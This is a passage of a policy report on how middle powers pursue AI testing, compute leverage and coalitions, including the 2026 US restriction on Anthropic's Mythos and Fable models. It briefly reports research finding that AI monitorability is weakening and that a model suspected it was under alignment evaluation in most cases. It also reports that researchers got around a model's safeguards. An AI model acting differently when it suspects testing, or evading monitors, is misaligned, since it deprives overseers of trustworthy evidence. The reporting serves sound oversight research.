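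The other members conceded at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States remained a member, and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced the Network's first list of agreed testing practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

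The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, on the margins of a machine learning conference, and completed their first full guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide explains how independent evaluators can decide what to test for, keep results comparable, draw out a model's best performance, and record what happened. The members plan to work on AI agents next. The guide should make one country's findings more useful to another, but it covers measurement, and governments would still have to agree on what result should stop a release.

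### Claude Mythos and the December report

In April 2026 the British institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. In one type of exercise, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025, and Mythos succeeded at them 73 percent of the time.

A harder exercise simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* therefore concludes only that the model could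 attack small, weakly defended systems once given access to the network. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a newer version later passed all of the institute's attack simulations.

Technology Secretary Liz Kendall used the April result in diplomacy within weeks, a good example of niche diplomacy. Sandle, reporting for Reuters, quotes her as saying that many countries were "extremely interested in working with us" to learn from the institute. She proposed that Britain work on AI security with other middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada, and said this should not be seen as weakening the relationship with the United States.

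Two governments soon agreed to work with Britain. Australia, which was still setting up its institute, signed an agreement with Britain in May to share expertise and do joint research. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes the German National Security Council's decision on 8 June to create an institute too. By the end of the month the British and German governments had issued a joint statement on research, testing and standards. Germany had promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to support such institutes, so the Mythos result was not the only reason for its decision, but it probably helped.

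Companies increasingly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning and block anything harmful. The December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), used the institute's tests of unreleased models to track whether such monitoring still works. It found that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

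*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the British government's AI Security Institute, covers models including a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Models may behave better in suspected tests than in ordinary use, which makes good results harder to trust. The report also shows that the institute was still getting unreleased American models nearly two years after Donald Trump returned to office, and months after Washington had cut off foreign access to one.

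### Whether knowledge has become authority

None of this obliges a developer to do anything. When the institute finds that a model is dangerous, the developer decides what happens next.

The August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues shows how common this is. They searched the original laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, up to 30 July 2026, for rules on general-purpose AI. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The final set contained 101 documents and 382 provisions.

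Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but Chile is among them because of a bill that has been before its legislature since 2024. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and the European Union and Brazil have more than half of those. Britain has twelve binding provisions, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

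The gap between the number of provisions and the number that are binding is widest for evaluation. The study found 136 provisions on evaluation, of which six are binding. Ninety allow companies or agencies to assess themselves, and most do not define a passing result. Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. This may be slightly too strong, because they also list an article of South Korea's 2025 AI law among the binding rules that apply to a model's developer.

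Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI. Only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings, for instance by fining a developer or restricting a model's sale, while the others can only measure and advise.

The study has two limits. The EU scores well partly because Schwab and colleagues built their categories from EU law. They also recorded what the rules say, which can differ from how people treat them. A Japanese interviewee said that companies in Japan take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a country with no binding AI law may still have some control over firms that operate within its borders. A laboratory in California seems less likely to treat British guidance as an order.

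Britain may be starting to change its position. In October 2026 the government announced new AI security measures, including planned changes to legislation (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The same month, the journalist Ros Taylor asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

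### Should middle powers try to regulate frontier development?

Anton Leicht argued in January 2026 that middle powers should stop trying to constrain frontier development from outside. The EU's AI Act was the most serious attempt, but in his view it has faltered because the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of it and enforcing it against American developers would be politically risky. International agreements cannot bind the United States because it treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Europe's earlier technology rules spread abroad when few politicians were paying attention, which is no longer the case.

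Leicht also argues that safety advocates who ask a country to sacrifice some of its own interests for the good of the world lose influence at home, including on questions where they could have been useful. He thinks they should help governments use AI well, prepare for its disruptions and avoid strategic blunders. A country that became stronger this way might later regain some influence over AI development.

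Much of this depends on whether a foreign rule can change the model itself. When the EU passed its data protection law, many companies rebuilt their systems and used them everywhere. AI rules may have less effect outside Europe, because a developer can sell the same model in every market and write extra documents for Europe alone. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. If that is right, Europe's rules would affect everyone who uses the model.

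Schwab and colleagues accept much of Leicht's case. They point out that most of the rules they found already concern deployment: what governments buy, what platforms carry, and which systems banks rely on. They reply that countries can close many of the gaps at home before any international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. Without needing US or Chinese agreement, a parliament could give its testing institute a legal mandate, specify who must receive its findings, or attach a penalty to an existing duty to report incidents.

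The reply is partly convincing, but a legal mandate could reduce the access to unreleased models that makes an institute useful. Developers show Britain these models partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds. If it could, they might send fewer models, or send them later. The EU, by contrast, has legal powers, but some researchers consider its AI Office too thinly staffed to use them. Combining British expertise with European powers could help, but it might make developers more careful about what they show the British.

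Canadian policy advisers asked similar questions at a meeting in the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026. One had recently returned from California and said that people inside the leading companies wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". Another, quoted in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, thought Canada could achieve little alone. If Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, the adviser said, "nothing would happen", because Canada did not have the chips to back it up. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition of middle powers that would have them.

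## Compute, supply chains and the search for leverage since 2025

The Canadian adviser said that nothing would happen if Carney called for a pause. The summits and the testing institutes have the same weakness, because they work only while other governments and the companies agree to take part. Since 2025, middle powers have paid more attention to what they could withhold, such as chipmaking machines, memory chips, or land and electricity for data centres.

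Carney made the best-known case for this approach at Davos in January 2026. He called the state of the world "a rupture, not a transition", as quoted by the German broadcaster DW. He said great powers had turned trade and supply chains into weapons, and middle powers had to cooperate because any country missing from the table would be "on the menu". According to the G7 Research Group, he also said Canada was working on AI with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres.

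### The June 2026 shutdown

Five months later, the US government's actions illustrated Carney's point. Anthropic had been giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that did so well in the British hacking tests, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it released two newer models built on the same system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners.

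On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both new models, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The order did not affect its other models. Lawfare calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of chips.

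The reason, which had little to do with allies, was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says weaker models could find the same flaws. There may have been a second reason. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cited a Wired report that American officials also objected to SK Telecom, a South Korean company they said had ties to China, having access to Mythos.

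Allied politicians were alarmed. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Others called for "sovereign AI", a national effort to control some of the models, data or compute a country relies on.

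Washington let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic had promised American officials earlier access to new models and faster warnings about ways around its safeguards. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its foreign partners could have Mythos 5. Anthropic's account of the negotiations does not mention any allied government, so the protests probably had little effect.

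### Holding a chokepoint

One response is to ensure that a cutoff would also hurt the United States. A country can do this if it has a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that few suppliers control. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* advises countries with such a position to keep investing in it. Others could look for a chokepoint further down the chain. AI may design a new medicine or robot, but someone still has to manufacture it, which gives Germany, Italy, Japan and India something to offer.

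Countries with no chokepoint could trade compute for access to AI models. American developers are short of data centres, so a government would offer a site, electricity and quick permits in return for a written promise to sell the same models there as in the United States. Leicht prefers contracts with companies to contracts with Washington, because a company with data centres abroad would have a reason to lobby against restrictions. He told 80,000 Hours that Britain's technology deal with the United States went badly after the Americans brought food safety standards into the talks.

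In such deals, getting data centres running quickly matters more than cheap energy or tax breaks, according to a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Leicht thinks a country would have to offer about a gigawatt, ten times the capacity of that data centre, within one to two years.

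Such a contract might not have helped in June. Leicht argued at the time that the shutdown did not break the principle of equal access, since Americans had lost Fable too. But the order applied only to foreigners, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. Leicht accepts that access to the most restricted models would also require governments and firms to meet American security standards, including on ties to China.

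Chokepoints also have a poor record as a source of leverage. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj points out that ASML gave the Netherlands almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls and mostly attracted American pressure. The United States could retaliate through trade, finance or defence, areas where the Dutch could threaten much less. guywj proposes pooling chokepoints, so that Washington would face Dutch machines, Korean memory, Japanese equipment and Canadian energy all at once. This would be much cheaper than building a frontier model, though Washington could still offer one member a separate deal.

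### South Korea's bet on alignment

South Korea has gone further with this strategy than most. Its companies supply roughly 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, according to Chanlett-Avery and Lee. *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026) describes a government that aligns with the United States to become hard to replace. Samsung and SK Hynix supply Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, and have agreed to work with OpenAI on its Stargate data centres. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive promised South Korea 260,000 advanced chips by 2030.

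The South Korean government is also paying for domestic models, partly as a hedge. It requires developers to design and train them from scratch, and it eliminated the internet company Naver from the competition for using a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. South Korean developers produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to science ministry figures reported in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

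So far, South Korea has used its position more to get chips and contracts than to influence American policy. Its advantage may not last, since Micron and TSMC are trying to catch up. More than half of the national power company's grid projects are also delayed, which is a serious problem if speed is what attracts data centres. Draudt-Véjares and Lee add that close integration could leave South Korea trapped if the United States withdrew from the region.

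### Adopting faster than others

A country may not need leverage over AI if it is better than others at using it. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers have lost the race to build frontier AI but could still lead in adapting their governments and economies to it. Middle powers have working bureaucracies and advanced industries to transform, and they do not have to spend their money on catching up.

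Leicht warns in his essay on the periphery that if a government makes its firms buy inferior domestic AI, they become less competitive, so it has to protect them from imports and then protect their suppliers too. He would instead make it easier for workers to change jobs. Denmark does this by combining weak job protection with generous but temporary unemployment insurance and retraining.

This strategy depends more on continued access than the other two. A hospital or bank that had rebuilt its work around Fable 5 would have suffered more in June than one that had barely started. Leicht and Ball recognise the problem, and their first open question is what arrangements could guarantee access. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht suggests buying from several suppliers and keeping less capable domestic models in reserve.

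### What a joint frontier model would cost

The most ambitious response is for middle powers to build a frontier model together. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) sets out what this would take, although he thinks it is unlikely to happen. By his own rough estimate, it would cost $500 billion over four years, with over half spent on about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and the data centres to hold them.

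| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Renting compute until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity, power plants and grid | 13 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Access to foreign coding agents | 3 |
| Subsidies and payments to keep public support | 80 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Some of these figures look low. Leicht allows $3 billion for energy running costs, but his data centres would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. At $70 per megawatt-hour, 5 gigawatts would cost about that much in a single year of full operation. Correcting this would not change the total much.

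The sum is large but affordable. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than the coalition would spend in four years. The comparison is a little unfair to the coalition, because those companies need data centres to serve billions of users, which the project would not have to do at first.

The members Leicht considers most likely are the EU, Canada and Australia, whose combined GDP is roughly $25 trillion. The project would cost them about 0.5 percent of that GDP each year for four years. If Britain, Japan and South Korea joined, the share would fall to about 0.35 percent. According to Reed (2026), every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the cost. At that rate, the cost had already reached about $600 billion by December.

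Access to American technology is a bigger obstacle than money. Nvidia is an American company, and a government that had just blocked foreigners from using Fable would have little reason to let them buy 3 million chips to build their own version. The project would also need American coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) until it had trained its own, and Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival ones.

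Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked chip sales, the coalition would withhold EUV machines, raw materials and perhaps memory. Nvidia, which needs those supplies and likes having many customers, would then lobby for the sales to continue. The plan's weak point is membership, because South Korea makes most of the memory and Leicht doubts that it would reliably join. Without South Korea, the coalition's strongest leverage would be ASML, but American export rules already cover some foreign equipment that uses American technology.

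Brookings proposes a smaller plan in which middle powers would share the cost of major training runs and compute, then concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where a buyer may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Governments would commit to buying from one another. Even this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. It would also not solve the problem that concerns Leicht, because the second-best model is not much help if the best American models are far ahead and Washington withholds them from other countries.

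### When each strategy pays

The choice between these strategies depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) defines four scenarios by how fast the frontier advances and how far the best models are ahead of cheap or open ones, which it calls the "frontier premium". The scenarios are "Chokepoint World", "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage".

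In the Chokepoint World scenario, AI progress is fast, and a few companies have a large lead with systems that nobody else can copy. The United States has the means and motive to ration access to these systems, so other countries need a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. Winter-Levy and colleagues think controlling a chokepoint would help a country in almost any future, but most in this one.

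If cheap models are nearly as good as frontier models, losing access to the frontier matters less because companies can switch to a cheap one. Adoption is then the best strategy, especially when progress is fast and slow-moving firms soon fall behind. A joint frontier model would be poor value because the coalition would spend $500 billion on something it could get almost for free.

The joint project makes most sense when the gap is large, but it also needs time. Leicht expects that deploying a frontier model would take about two years if all goes well. If progress is fast, the American developers would be far ahead by then. The project therefore looks most feasible when progress is slow and the gap is still large, even though it is motivated by the fear of fast progress.

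The evidence on the size of the gap is mixed. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* notes that a popular Chinese model cost $1.15 per million tokens (the chunks of text that models produce), compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6, and argues that the difference in capability was small. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model. British testers placed it four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, which is a long lag at the pace of progress in 2026.

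### What governments have agreed and built

Most of the agreements so far are promises to cooperate, and Canada has been the most active in making them. EUbusiness' *EU strengthens Canada digital partnership* reports that Canada's memorandum with the EU includes work on large AI infrastructure and on giving companies and researchers access to compute. In February 2026, Canada launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany, under which the two countries would name contacts to write a work plan, according to the AI Governance Tracker. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) followed a meeting of ministers at the New Delhi summit. These are the changing, issue-by-issue coalitions that Carney called "variable geometry", but they fall well short of a shared laboratory.

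Middle powers also have little to build a joint project from. Leicht would have it absorb teams from France's Mistral and from Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which he lists as one organisation. He would not keep the companies as they are, because he thinks top researchers would not join developers that had never come close to the frontier.

Europe's main compute project is to build large data centres called AI gigafactories. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven, with up to €10 billion of public money and a target of at least €20 billion from private investors. The total is about $35 billion, or 7 percent of Leicht's budget. Japan's Noetra, a project to build models for robots and industry, has 44 investors. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, less than 1 percent of the number Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. Both Noetra and Mistral rely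 on Nvidia, so Washington could interfere with either.

Meanwhile, middle powers have kept siding with the United States by joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to models, and reduce dependence on China. India joined at the New Delhi summit. France at first objected to the EU joining, but the EU signed in late June, within weeks of the order against Anthropic. By September the group had 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea.

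Joining Pax Silica while planning for more independence could be hedging of the kind Higgott describes, but Washington may make it harder to do both. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that said countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The letter was probably aimed at China's new AI organisation, but Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers.

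### Using leverage for safety

Most of these plans aim to secure access to American AI, but middle powers could also try to make its development safer. An article in The Korea Times proposes that South Korea and others convene talks on slowing AI down, because they can do so without appearing to seek dominance. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how hard it would be to reach an enforceable agreement in which "they slow down and we slow down".

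Enforcement requires a way to check that both sides comply. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that the opacity of AI systems creates an opportunity for states with technical skill and some freedom to manoeuvre. Since nobody can fully explain how a model works, trust has to come from certification, audits and disclosure, which a third country could provide. Its examples are South Korea, Singapore and India. Countries that make memory chips or chipmaking machines could also help inspectors estimate how much compute each side has, because they know how much they have sold and to whom.

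According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China objects to opening its models to outsiders. A neutral inspector might make an agreement easier for China to accept, but the inspector would still be an outsider, and few candidates are clearly neutral. South Korea and India have both signed Pax Silica, and the international network of testing institutes includes the United States but not China.

Middle powers also could not easily force the two sides to negotiate. Leicht's coercion shield might work because Washington would only have to keep selling chips. If middle powers demanded a slowdown, Washington would have to risk its lead over China, and the same threats would probably not be enough.

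The opposite design starts with the United States and China because their companies build nearly all the frontier models. The two governments would agree on limits first, and other countries would join later. Fewer parties would need to agree, and no third country could block the deal, but middle powers would have little say over its terms. It is also unclear what the two governments would negotiate for. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* observes that neither has settled what winning the race would mean. If they did reach an agreement, they might still want inspectors from a country both could tolerate.
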